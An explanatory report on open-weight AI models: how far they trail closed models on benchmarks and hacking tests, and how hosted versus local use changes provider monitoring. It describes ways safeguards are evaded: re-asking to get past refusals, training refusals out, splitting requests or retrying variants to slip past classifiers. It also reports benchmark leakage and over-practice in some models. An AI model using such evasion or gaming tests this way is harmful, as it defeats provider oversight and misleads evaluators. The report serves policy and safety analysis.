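# Open-weight AI models: whether they will stay close to the frontier, and what follows if anyone can run them unmonitored

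## Open weights, closed models and what monitoring does

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. A closed model's weights stay with its developer, and other people can use it only by sending requests over the internet to servers run by the developer or a partner company. The models behind ChatGPT and Claude are closed. The best-known open-weight models now come mostly from China, and they trail the best closed ones. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, put the average lag at four months in May 2026 in its running tracker, *Open-weight models*.

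Whether a model is open or closed matters for safety because a company that runs a model on its own servers can read what people ask, block some requests, ban users and switch the model off. If it publishes the weights, it can't do any of this with the copies other people download.

### What developers publish and what they keep

A language model is a very long calculation on text that software has turned into numbers. The weights are the values in that calculation that training has set, and they hold whatever the model has learned. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, says a working model has three parts, which are the architecture (the layout of the calculation), the weights, and the inference code that runs the two together. Training takes an enormous amount of computing, but its product is a set of files. When the Beijing company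 Moonshot AI published Kimi K3 in July 2026, its 2.8 trillion parameters took up 1.56 terabytes on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). A model of that size fits on one ordinary hard drive, though running it takes a rack of expensive chips.

People often call such models "open source", which is usually wrong. Under the Open Source Initiative's definition, anyone must be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose without asking permission. The developer must also publish the weights, the complete code for training and running the model, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Most prominent releases include only the weights. Meta promoted its Llama models as open source for years, but Capacity Media's *Show Your Training Data* points out that the company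 did not disclose how it chose its data and used its own modified licence.

Models that are open-weight but not open source can have permissive or restrictive licences. OpenAI published its gpt-oss models under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence with few conditions. GeekWire reported that this let Amazon offer them to its cloud customers while OpenAI still had an exclusive cloud arrangement with Microsoft. Kimi K3's licence is more restrictive, requiring any company that sells access to models as a service, and whose group takes in more than $20 million over twelve months, to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use. The year before, Moonshot had asked only that very large products display the name "Kimi K2". Willison credits the company with calling K3 "open weight" and never "open source".

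Licence restrictions like these constrain firms with revenue and lawyers much more than an anonymous person with a copy of the files. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Llama models were used for Chinese military purposes although Meta's licence explicitly prohibited it, and concludes that technical access to the weights is a more pressing concern than the legal terms. A restrictive licence therefore makes it hardly any easier than a free one to monitor and stop misuse.

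### Four ways to use a model

People often confuse hosted models with proprietary ones. A hosted model runs on a company's servers, whoever owns the weights, while a proprietary (closed) model is one whose weights are private. Many open-weight models are hosted. In December 2025 Amazon's cloud division added 18 of them in one day to Bedrock, its service for using models over the internet, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock adds 18 fully managed open weight models* (2025). Kimi K3 can be used either hosted or locally. Moonshot hosts it, but stopped taking new subscribers three days after the launch because demand exceeded its computing capacity, as Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* recounts. After the weights were released, seven providers were offering the model through OpenRouter, a gateway that passes requests on to many hosts. Anyone with enough hardware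 can also run K3 as a local model, on machines they control, where no provider sees the requests.

| Way of using the model | Who can see requests | Who can filter them | Who can ban a user | Who can withdraw the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own service | The developer | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Third-party host of open weights | The host, not the developer | The host, if it chooses | The host, from its own service | The host, from its own service; other copies remain |
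| Rented server | The user; the cloud company does not normally process the requests | The user | The cloud company can close the account | The cloud company can cut off the server; the user can move the weights |
| Own machine | The user | The user | Nobody | Nobody |

Developers have the most control over a model when they run it on their own service. In June 2026, Anthropic, the maker of Claude, halted access to a powerful model after the Trump administration declared the company's most advanced models a security risk and banned all non-US users from them (Good Morning America, *Anthropic halts access to powerful AI model*, 2026). Such an order could not have cut off access to copies of a model already stored on private drives.

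A closed model can also run on a partner's cloud, where its developer may not be able to see how it is used. AWS keeps the models it hosts in accounts that their developers cannot access, according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*, so any monitoring is left to AWS.

Hosts vary a great deal in how much they monitor. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* sets out different rules for different models on the same service. AWS keeps all traffic to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 for up to 30 days, except for some approved customers. For OpenAI's closed models, it keeps only traffic flagged by an automated check. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models are exempt from both rules, though AWS may still use automated abuse detection and can suspend customers who break its terms. Fireworks does not log prompts or answers for the open models it hosts unless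 the customer opts in, according to its *Zero Data Retention*. Google may keep prompts flagged by its safety classifiers for up to 90 days, according to OpenRouter, and a similar arrangement covers open-weight models on its cloud.

OpenRouter publishes each provider's retention terms and lets customers exclude providers, so a user who dislikes one host's policy can pick another. A ban shuts the user out of only one of several hosts that offer the same weights. The main exception to these host-by-host policies is child sexual abuse material, which OpenRouter screens for even in traffic that nobody stores.

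So a hosted model is one that somebody could monitor, which is weaker than saying that somebody does.

On a rented server, the user installs the weights and runs the software, and the cloud company supplies the machine. The company still has some leverage. AWS's service terms, for example, let it demand information about what a customer has put on its machines to check compliance. But the prompts do not pass through an AWS model service, so AWS would need a reason to ask, such as a complaint or an attack traced back to the server.

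Even that leverage is gone when people run a model on their own machines, and criminals get the same privacy as hospitals. This independence from the provider is also much of the appeal of open weights. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists among their benefits that no data returns to the provider and that no provider can change or retire a model people depend on.

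### One harmful request, hosted and local

Protections against misuse come in two kinds. Model-level safeguards are built into the weights, mainly by training the model to refuse harmful requests. System-level safeguards depend on the software and staff of the company hosting the model. Anthropic has described its system in more detail than most companies. Suppose someone asks its hosted model for malware that will spread through a company's network.

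Classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that look for particular kinds of misuse, check the request first. Anthropic says they check every user request on Fable 5 and 5.1. When a classifier flags a request, the service can pass it to a less capable model. In biology, for example, Anthropic reroutes it to Opus 5, which has less knowledge that would help an attacker. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) says the service can also add instructions that steer the model away from a harmful answer, or stop the answer altogether. Classifiers also flag harmless questions from honest users, and Anthropic acknowledges that it currently blocks more than it would like.

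If the request gets past the classifier, perhaps because the user has disguised it as routine testing, the model may still refuse. If the model answers, classifiers also check its output for harmful material, and they may detect malware there even when the request hid its purpose.

A slower stage of monitoring examines many requests together. Someone can split an attack into innocent-looking pieces, or send hundreds of slight variations of one prompt in the hope that one gets through, and no single message reveals either tactic. *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives this as Anthropic's reason for keeping prompts and outputs of its most capable models for 30 days on every platform that offers them. Automated tools summarize individual exchanges and look for patterns across an account. By default no employee can read the stored conversations, but a small group of approved reviewers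 can open flagged ones, and a log that they cannot alter records each access.

The last step is to ban the account. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026. In the same period, it received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. The number of bans is hard to interpret because it covers every breach of the company's terms, including use from countries it does not serve, and because one person can open many accounts. It shows that Anthropic enforces its terms on a large scale, but not how much serious misuse goes undetected.

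Some business customers have contracts under which the provider stores nothing, an arrangement called zero data retention. Classifiers and enforcement still apply to all of the traffic, as Anthropic states for its own version, but the provider is less able to detect misuse spread across several requests. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) says that the company's existing checks under these contracts judge each interaction alone, and previews a system that would look at related interactions together. Automated software would examine them in storage that the customer controls, and OpenAI's staff would see only the category and severity of an alert.

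When a user sends the same request to a local model, it is processed on the user's own machine, and no classifier reads it unless the user has installed one. The model may still refuse, but that is the only safeguard described above that remains. When AISI tested DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model, on hacking tasks, the model occasionally declined, and the testers got past this by asking again a few times. Repeated attempts like these reveal an attacker on a monitored service, but on a local machine they only use some electricity. AISI notes that a user with the weights can also often train the refusals out. No outside party logs what the model writes, and there is no account to close.

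The developer of an open-weight model can still take precautions before release. Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training to limit malicious use, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. But if a weakness turns up a month after release, Moonshot can only publish a better model and hope that people switch to it, while Anthropic can retrain a classifier for all its users the same day.

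### Who publishes weights

As of December 2026 the leading open-weight model on general tests is Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot offered on its own service from 23 October and released for download in early November. It has about 2.8 trillion parameters, all of which must sit in memory. Like most models of this size it is a mixture-of-experts, meaning it uses only some of its parameters, in this case 104 billion, for each token (a word or piece of a word). The other main Chinese developers are DeepSeek (the V4 models), Alibaba (the Qwen family) and Z.ai, whose GLM-5.3 leads the open-weight models on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability. Outside China there are Mistral Large 4, from France, and Amazon's 1.1-trillion-parameter Ergo, released on 1 December. Business Standard's *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter model* reports that customers can download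 Ergo or use it on Bedrock, where Amazon stores neither prompts nor outputs. Ergo's licence has a $20 million clause much like Moonshot's, and International Business Times' *Why Jeff Bezos Is Cheering as Amazon Gives Away Ergo* adds that the training data and code remain private.

Meta's Llama models led open weights in 2023 and much of 2024. SemiAnalysis, which combined four benchmarks into one score, found that open models did not catch up with GPT-3.5 Turbo, by then an old model, until Llama 3.1 in July 2024. Five months later DeepSeek V3 roughly matched GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model. In January 2025 DeepSeek-R1 rivalled OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, at a far lower price. By July 2026 a ranking of developers in Interconnects, a newsletter that follows open models, put Moonshot third and Z.ai fifth and marked both as publishing weights. Meta came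 sixth, with a model that was not marked as having published weights.

### Three questions that are easy to run together

Whether the gap between closed and open models lasts will affect how long it takes for a dangerous ability first seen in a closed model to appear in a downloadable one. AISI treats that interval as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed systems can find and fix weaknesses. A lag of four months and a lag of four years call for very different plans, but either one only delays private access to the ability.

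Where people run models will depend largely on cost and convenience. Even if open-weight models catch up with closed ones, most people might still use them through a hosting provider, because few want to buy and maintain the hardware. Providers could then monitor most use, although some hosts log nothing. Monitoring could still miss the people who matter most here, because someone planning an attack has more reason than an accountant or a student to accept the trouble and expense of running a model locally.

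The harm from unmonitored use also depends on the marginal risk, which is how much a model adds to what an attacker could already do with search engines, existing tools and skilled accomplices. Millions of unmonitored copies may do little harm if the marginal risk is small. But if it is large, even 1% of use going unmonitored could be dangerous, however well the other 99% is monitored.

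## How far behind open models score on general benchmarks

On general benchmarks, the best open-weight models of 2026 have mostly matched closed models that were two to six months old. On tests whose questions are kept private, the lag has been about eight to ten months. These estimates vary partly because the tests differ and partly because people use "lag" for different measures.

### Computing a lag

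If an open model scores S and its weights come out on day D, its lag is D − T(S), where T(S) is the release date of the first publicly available closed model that scored at least S.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculates the lag for several well-known releases using the Progress Index, a general score from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level on 1 September 2026, and Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, so the lag was 64 days.

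| Open model | Weights published | Lag at release | Date of the matching closed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 23 July 2024 | 71 days | 13 May 2024 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | 130 days | 12 September 2024 |
| Kimi K3 | 27 July 2026 | 95 days | 23 April 2026 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 4 November 2026 | 64 days | 1 September 2026 |
| Amazon Ergo | 1 December 2026 | 175 days | 9 June 2026 |

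The dates in the last column are the days on which GPT-4o, o1-preview, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 came out.

By 3 December K3.1 Pro's lag had grown from 64 days to 93, and Ergo's from 175 to 177, though none of the models had changed. The lag is counted from the date a closed model first matched the best open score, so it grows by one day every day until a better open model comes out, and then it drops. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in late July. If no other open model overtook it, the lag had reached 194 days by 3 November, and K3.1 Pro cut it to 64 the next day. The average over those months would be about 145 days, or nearly five months, although both Kimi models were only two or three months behind when they came out.

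The lag also depends slightly on which release date is used. Moonshot launched K3 on its own service on 16 July and promised the weights for 27 July, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). Counting from the launch shortens the lag by 11 days for K3 and by 12 days for K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot hosted from 23 October. A customer choosing between services would count from the launch, but nobody can run a model unmonitored until the weights are out.

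The formula also rounds in the open model's favour. Ergo's 323 points put it level with Fable 5, from June. If it had scored a few points more, the formula would have matched it to the next closed model up, perhaps Fable 5.1 from September, even if it still fell well short of that model. That could have cut the lag by almost three months.

The lag can also be measured by how long only closed models had reached a given level. Fable 5 reached 323 points on 9 June. Kimi K3 was still below that in July, so if K3.1 Pro was the first open model to pass it, the lag at that level was 148 days. K3.1 Pro's own lag is only 64 days because it passed Fable 5's score and reached a level that closed models had attained more recently. The 148 days are a better guide to preparation time, since defenders worry about when anyone can download a model with a particular ability.

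Estimates of how far Llama 3.1 405B lagged behind closed models depend on which closed model it is compared with. In November 2024, Epoch AI estimated that open models were about a year behind, and TIME's *The Gap Between Open and Closed AI Models Might Be Shrinking* reported that Llama 3.1 405B had taken 16 months to match the first version of GPT-4. Raschka puts its lag at 71 days. The two figures can both be right, because the model surpassed the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and roughly matched GPT-4o, released in May 2024.

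### Putting many tests on one scale

No single benchmark works well for comparing a model from 2024 with one from 2026. According to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), most saturate within years or even months, meaning that the best models all score too close to the maximum for the test to distinguish them. The paper addresses this by combining many benchmarks into one scale.

The usual method for this is item response theory, which comes from the design of school and university exams. It gives each model an ability and each test a difficulty, and assumes that

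expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (ability − difficulty))),

where a is how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. A computer fits all the scores at once. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared if enough other models link their tests together. The curve flattens near the top, so moving from 90% to 95% takes almost twice the gain in ability that moving from 50% to 60% does. A plain average of scores would count the first gain as half the second.

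Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* explains that the Progress Index is an estimate of this kind. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is another, and combines dozens of benchmarks in mathematics, programming, computer use, general knowledge and other areas. Epoch AI takes many of the scores from outside leaderboards, and for some older tests it uses the scores developers reported for their own models.

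In October 2025 Epoch AI found that open models had trailed by an average of three months since January 2023, or about 7 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026 it reported an average lag of four months for the year to date, or 8 points (90% confidence interval 7 to 11). Eight points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The extra month is weak evidence that the gap is widening, because the second average covers only the first five months of 2026, while the first covers almost three years.

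Epoch's four-month figure differs from Raschka's lags in two ways. Epoch averages the lag over every day of the period, which raises the figure by including the long waits between releases. It also treats an open model as having caught up if the closed model is not significantly better, which lowers the figure. To check this, Epoch resamples the benchmark scores many times and refits the index, and the open model needs to come out ahead in only 5% of the runs. If Epoch required the open model's estimated score to be strictly higher, the average would be six months.

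Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, reached a similar figure using a different kind of measurement. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of task a model can complete half the time, with length measured by how long a human expert would need. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) fitted trends to METR's results and put open models 4.4 months behind. Mozilla promotes open models, and its chief technology officer has called the report partly advocacy, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. However, the report's estimate of the gap is no smaller than Epoch's.

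The two estimates agree less well on how much ability those months represent. In Mozilla's fit, the length of task that closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, so 4.4 months is 0.8 of a doubling, and the best closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open models can. Epoch AI notes that when it launched its index, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's task length. At that rate, an 8-point gap would mean that closed models handle tasks about three times as long. The conversion may have changed since then, but the difference between the two results is a reason not to treat "four months" as a fixed amount of ability.

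These averages also combine very uneven results on different kinds of work. In Mozilla's comparison, Kimi K3 entered a ranking of website-building ability in first place. On professional tasks graded by experts, Claude Fable 5 led it by 92 Elo points, winning about 63% of head-to-head comparisons. When models had to find several facts scattered through a million tokens of text, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and DeepSeek V4-Pro 41%. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reported that AISI found a lag of four to seven months on hacking tasks. All these comparisons use the largest open models, and those small enough for a home computer are further behind.

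### Leaked and over-practised tests

A 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks found that open models were roughly eight to ten months behind closed models on the eight benchmarks with private questions, and four to six months behind on the nine public ones. It measured the lag as the time between the first closed model and the first open model to cross each of a series of score thresholds, usually set five percentage points apart. The gap was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and had since grown on both kinds of benchmark.

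Open developers may be training their models for the public tests. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) distinguishes two ways of doing this. In "benchleaking", the test's own questions, answers or hidden grading rules get into the training data. In "benchmaxxing", a developer trains a model heavily on similar tasks without using the test itself. Either can raise a model's score more than its general ability.

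The paper has evidence of both for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the open model at the top of Raschka's chart. The model succeeded 83.8% of the time on 89 familiar programming tasks and 68.0% of the time on versions with slightly changed requirements or starting code, a drop of 15.8 percentage points. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell by 13.3 points. Drops like these suggest over-practice, though some of the changed tasks may be harder.

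The evidence of leaking comes from Terminal-Bench 4.0, where a model carries out tasks on a computer's command line and hidden tests check the results. One task is to write a four-part harmony in the style of a Bach chorale, and its instructions give no vocal ranges. When the testers asked K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, the list included all four ranges that the hidden tests check. During ordinary attempts, K3.1 Pro brought up apparent hidden rules on 9 of 63 tasks, and Kimi K3 did so on 1 of 63. When the testers asked for a list of instructions, K3.1 Pro brought up such rules on 34 of 66 tasks, and K3 did so on 6 of 66.

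Terminal-Bench 4.0 makes up 10% of Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, according to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. If K3.1 Pro solved every task on which it recalled hidden rules unprompted, and would have failed all of them without recalling the rules, its index score would be 1.4 points too high. The error would be about 5 points if we instead used the share of tasks from the list-making test. Raschka's Progress Index has a different scale, so neither figure can be converted into days of lag, but 5 points would matter in rankings where the leaders are often only a few points apart.

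Those reruns covered only open-weight models, so they don't show whether closed models would lose as much on the changed tasks. Contamination also varies widely among open developers. The same paper checked four base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, an old programming test, along with their reference solutions. When the researchers marked every leaked question wrong across 20 benchmarks, its average fell from 85.2 to 68.6, moving it from first of the four to last. DeepSeek's base model lost 1.5 points.

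Other evidence suggests that public tests are a fair guide. *GIM* (2026) compared 47 model configurations on the public and private halves of one test and found almost the same ranking on both, with a correlation of about 0.97. No model stood out as doing better on the public half.

GIM allows a fairer comparison because its public and private halves test the same skills. Among the 17 benchmarks, the public and private ones test different skills. All three reasoning benchmarks are private, so closed models may lead on the private ones because they reason better. Testers who want to keep their questions secret also tend to run open models through outside hosts, and a badly configured host can lower a model's score. But the public half of a new test has had little time to leak, so GIM may be a poor guide to older tests that developers have practised on for a year. Contamination is well established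 for particular models, including K3.1 Pro. Accounting for it could change the estimated average lag by anything from a little to several months, and is more likely to lengthen it than shorten it.

### Points, months and unreleased models

People often report the gap in benchmark points, but that gap can move quite differently from the lag in months. According to Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*, Mozilla's first edition, in July 2026, put the closed lead at 8.04 percentage points in January 2024, 0.5 in August 2024, close to zero in February 2025 and 3.3 most recently. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by the developer yaroslavvb (2026), found that the longest lag on record came between the August and February figures, in December 2024, when DeepSeek V3 matched Claude 3 Opus, released 9.8 months earlier.

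Closed models had improved slowly during 2024. SemiAnalysis attributes this to OpenAI's priorities, since GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were meant to make GPT-4 cheaper and faster rather than smarter. An open model can be many months late but only one point behind if the best closed models have barely improved, while a model only two months late may be far behind in ability if they have improved quickly. On 3 December 2026, K3.1 Pro's lag was 93 days, but it scored 337 points and the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. That 31-point gap is more than twice the gap between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

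Saturated tests make a gap in points look small, and replacing them can suddenly widen it. In July, Kimi K3 scored 57 on the Intelligence Index and Claude Fable 5 scored 60. In September, Artificial Analysis changed several of the index's tests, and Tom's Hardware then found K3 at 44 and the newer Fable 5.1 at 53. The gap had tripled from 3 points to 9, although K3 had not got worse. Some of the change came from the new tests and some from the new closed model, but the totals alone don't show how much each contributed.

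All of these lags start at the closed model's public release, but its developer had it earlier. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release, according to SemiAnalysis. The newsletter estimates 114 days for Claude Fable 5, based on a guess that Anthropic finished training the related Mythos model in mid-February 2026. If the guess is right, Amazon published Ergo about 289 days after Anthropic had a comparable model, rather than 175. Epoch gives unreleased models and private tests as reasons its own estimate may understate the gap.

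This matters more for judging how much warning the world gets than for comparing products. A developer that tests a dangerous ability in-house and tells defenders about it gives them extra months to prepare. If it tells no one, everyone else's preparation time starts at the public release.

### Trend lines as forecasts

In June 2026, Dborin, a founder of the AI company Doubleword, found that open models' average lag across all 18 benchmarks available from Artificial Analysis had stayed almost completely flat, at just under five months. The title, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026), comes from a straight line drawn through the lags on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which had been shrinking since summer 2024. The line reached zero around 3 December 2026. Coding accounted for much of the improvement, with its lag falling from 15 months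 to one or two, while the lag on most other benchmarks had grown moderately.

Open models had not caught up by the date the line implied, which is also the date of Raschka's post. K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and the best American open model, Ergo, was 177 days behind. The test is inexact because Raschka used the Progress Index and Artificial Analysis has rebuilt the Intelligence Index several times since June, but a 31-point deficit is hard to attribute to the choice of index.

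The flat average did better, but it implied a lag of nearly five months and Raschka measured three. A month earlier, on the day before K3.1 Pro's weights came out, the same method could have given more than six. The lag in 2026 is better described as moving between two and six months as models come out than as shrinking steadily.

The straight line had other weaknesses that were visible in June. It was bound to slope down, because it started in 2024, when the lag on this index was long, and ended just after a run of strong Chinese releases, when the lag was short. Yaroslavvb's chart of the same index showed a low of 2.2 months for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 3.4 months for GLM-5.2. *how far do open weights trail the frontier*, a post from the same month, redrew the chart with Epoch's index and got a noticeably different curve, without the steep drop at the end. It tentatively attributed the difference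 to the Intelligence Index being a weighted average, which does not account for scores flattening near the top of a test.

SemiAnalysis makes the argument for convergence more carefully. It divides the history of language models into three eras, each with its own benchmarks, and finds that in each new era open models take about half as long to catch the closed model that started it. They took 8.5 months in the reasoning era and 4.8 in the current era of AI agents. Another halving would bring the time to about two and a half months. But that forecast would rest on only three data points, and the one for the reasoning era depends on which tests are used. The analysis of 17 benchmarks found that DeepSeek-R1 crossed several of the same thresholds as o1-preview only 4.3 months later. With that figure, the time to catch up hardly changed between the last two eras.

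Another forecast follows from the trends in Mozilla's report. Mozilla estimates that the length of tasks open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, while for closed models it doubles every 5.5 months. Open models thus gain 1/3.9 − 1/5.5, or about 0.075 of a doubling, each month. They start 0.8 of a doubling behind, so they would catch up after roughly 11 months, in August 2027, if both trends continued. Mozilla does not make this prediction, and writes in a caption that the gap "resets every release cycle".

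The date when the lines meet depends heavily on the rates. If open models' task length doubled every 4.5 months instead of 3.9, the lines would take about 20 months to meet. Extended back to January 2025, the original rates imply that open models were then more than a year behind. But Raschka puts DeepSeek-R1, the most famous case of an open model catching up, 130 days behind, and the 17 benchmarks show the smallest gap of the whole period at that time. Task length may have followed a different trend from those measures, but the mismatch makes these rates a poor basis for predicting when open models will next catch up.

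## Government and independent tests of the gap

Government testers estimated that the leading open-weight models of spring and summer 2026 were four to eight months behind closed ones. Much of their work concerns hacking, where a short lag leaves defenders little time to prepare.

The two main testers are Britain's AISI and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Neither sells a model, and both pick their own tests, whereas a developer can choose to publish only the benchmarks on which its model does well.

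### AISI's short and long hacking tests

In July 2026 AISI compared two open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with older closed ones. It gave them 70 tasks, each testing a particular skill such as attacking a website, breaking encryption or working out what a finished program does. Eighteen suit a technically trained person who is new to security, and eight need someone with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at every task.

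GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier. AISI matched V4-Pro to Opus 4.5, which was five months older. But *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) places V4-Pro between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 on the same tasks. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, so the gap may be slightly longer than five months.

AISI also uses cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. One of them, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines and a 32-step attack path, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours to complete. Each model made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, finishing level with Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. V4-Pro fell short of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best closed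 models at hacking.

AISI had found lags of six to ten months in internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025. However, the closed models that GLM-5.2 matched all predate April 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI has seen. AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open models will repeat those jumps.

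For a separate study, researchers built a set of 291 hacking tasks and rated each by how long it would take a person. Ten security professionals helped to calibrate these times. According to 4o4-ai's *Import AI 452*, the study put GLM-5, an earlier Z.ai model, 5.7 months behind the closed frontier.

The open models were also much cheaper to run. AISI calculated that, on tasks both models solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 at the developers' advertised prices. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, about 45 times as much as V4-Pro at $0.28. Part of that difference comes from choosing Opus for the comparison. CAISI compared V4-Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, a cheap closed model of similar general ability, and found V4-Pro between 53% cheaper and 41% more expensive, depending on the benchmark.

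### How CAISI turns scores into months

In May 2026 CAISI reported that V4-Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. It had committed in advance to the nine benchmarks it used, which covered hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

CAISI combines the results with a simple version of the exam-scoring method that Epoch AI uses for its index. A model rated 400 points higher in ability has ten times the odds of solving any given task, where the odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure.

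GPT-5.5, the strongest closed model in the comparison, scored 1,260, and V4-Pro scored 800. A 460-point difference means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 14 times V4-Pro's. GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks that V4-Pro solves half the time, and about 60% of the harder tasks that V4-Pro solves one time in ten. The older US model that CAISI found closest to V4-Pro in ability was GPT-5, released eight months before V4-Pro.

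DeepSeek's own results had put V4-Pro about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which suggested a lag of only two months. The disagreement comes largely from the choice of tests. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, V4-Pro scored 90% and GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On a private set of abstract puzzles, V4-Pro scored 46% and GPT-5.5 scored 79%.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model matched GPT-5.2, which was six months older, on overall ability, and Opus 4.6, which was four months older, on hacking. CAISI downloaded the weights, ran them on its own servers, and checked the set-up by reproducing two of Z.ai's published results. A badly configured host is therefore unlikely to explain GLM-5.2's weaker scores.

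GLM-5.2 was furthest behind GPT-5.5 on PortBench, a private test that CAISI wrote. Models have to rewrite a command-line program in another programming language, and hidden tests check whether the new version works.

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench (private, software) | 41.7% | 60.7% | 78.0% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (public, software) | 75.3% | 87.1% | 81.0% |
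| GPQA-Diamond (public, science) | 91.4% | 90.9% | 95.5% |
| SMT 2025 (public, mathematics) | 97.8% | 95.7% | 98.7% |

GPT-5.5's odds of success are about 1.4 times GLM-5.2's on the public software test and about 5 times GLM-5.2's on PortBench. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than even Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

Leaked questions or heavy practice on public tests could explain this. PortBench also involves a different kind of work, because rewriting a program is a bigger job than fixing one reported fault in it. A single private test can't separate these explanations.

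### The joint test of Kimi K3

UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together in July 2026, a few days before Moonshot published the model's weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers the 32-step network attack and ExploitBench, a public benchmark built on 41 recent flaws in the part of Chrome that runs code from websites.

In the network attack, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest US models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten runs, while the two most reliable closed models had completed it in six and seven of ten.

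On ExploitBench, a model gets a vulnerable version of the software and the patch that fixes it, and tries to build the most powerful attack it can. It earns points for milestones such as causing a crash, reading and changing memory, and finally making the target run any code the attacker likes. K3 earned 32% of the points and GLM-5.2 earned 24%. K3 did not reach the final milestone in any of the 41 tasks, while the strongest models reached it in 20 on average.

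K3 seems weaker on ExploitBench than its general scores would suggest. Raschka found it level with GPT-5.5 on general ability, but it scored nearly nine points below the 40.7% that GPT-5.5 got in CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2. Scores vary between the two reports, but by less than that for GLM-5.2, which scored 21.4% in one and 24% in the other.

UK AISI and CAISI did not estimate K3's lag in months. They called the results preliminary, and K3's place on CAISI's hacking scale has a wide margin of error because it rests on ExploitBench alone. The single completed run also gives only a rough estimate, since one success in ten is compatible with a true success rate of anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

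### Why longer tasks widen the gap

Small differences in reliability at each step can become large differences over a whole attack. If an attack has 32 steps and a model gets only one try at each, a model that succeeds at 98.9% of steps will finish 70% of its runs, while one that succeeds at 93.1% will finish 10%. The best closed model and K3 finished roughly 70% and 10% of their runs, respectively. This calculation is only an illustration, because real attacks allow retries and some steps are much harder than others.

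K3's completed run fits this explanation, because K3 could not have finished even once if it were unable to do one of the essential steps. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security research company Irregular, reaches a similar view from different tests. Irregular found that K3 did well on short technical tasks and was the first open-weight model to solve any of the company's multi-stage attack scenarios. K3 solved nothing in Irregular's hardest suite, which requires new research on real targets. Irregular attributes the remaining gap less to basic security knowledge than to reliability and efficiency over long operations.

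Reliability probably doesn't explain the whole gap. K3 never reached full code execution in 41 tries, which looks more like a missing skill, since a model that merely slipped up often should have succeeded at least occasionally. AISI could not tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled because it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or because it could not keep a long plan going.

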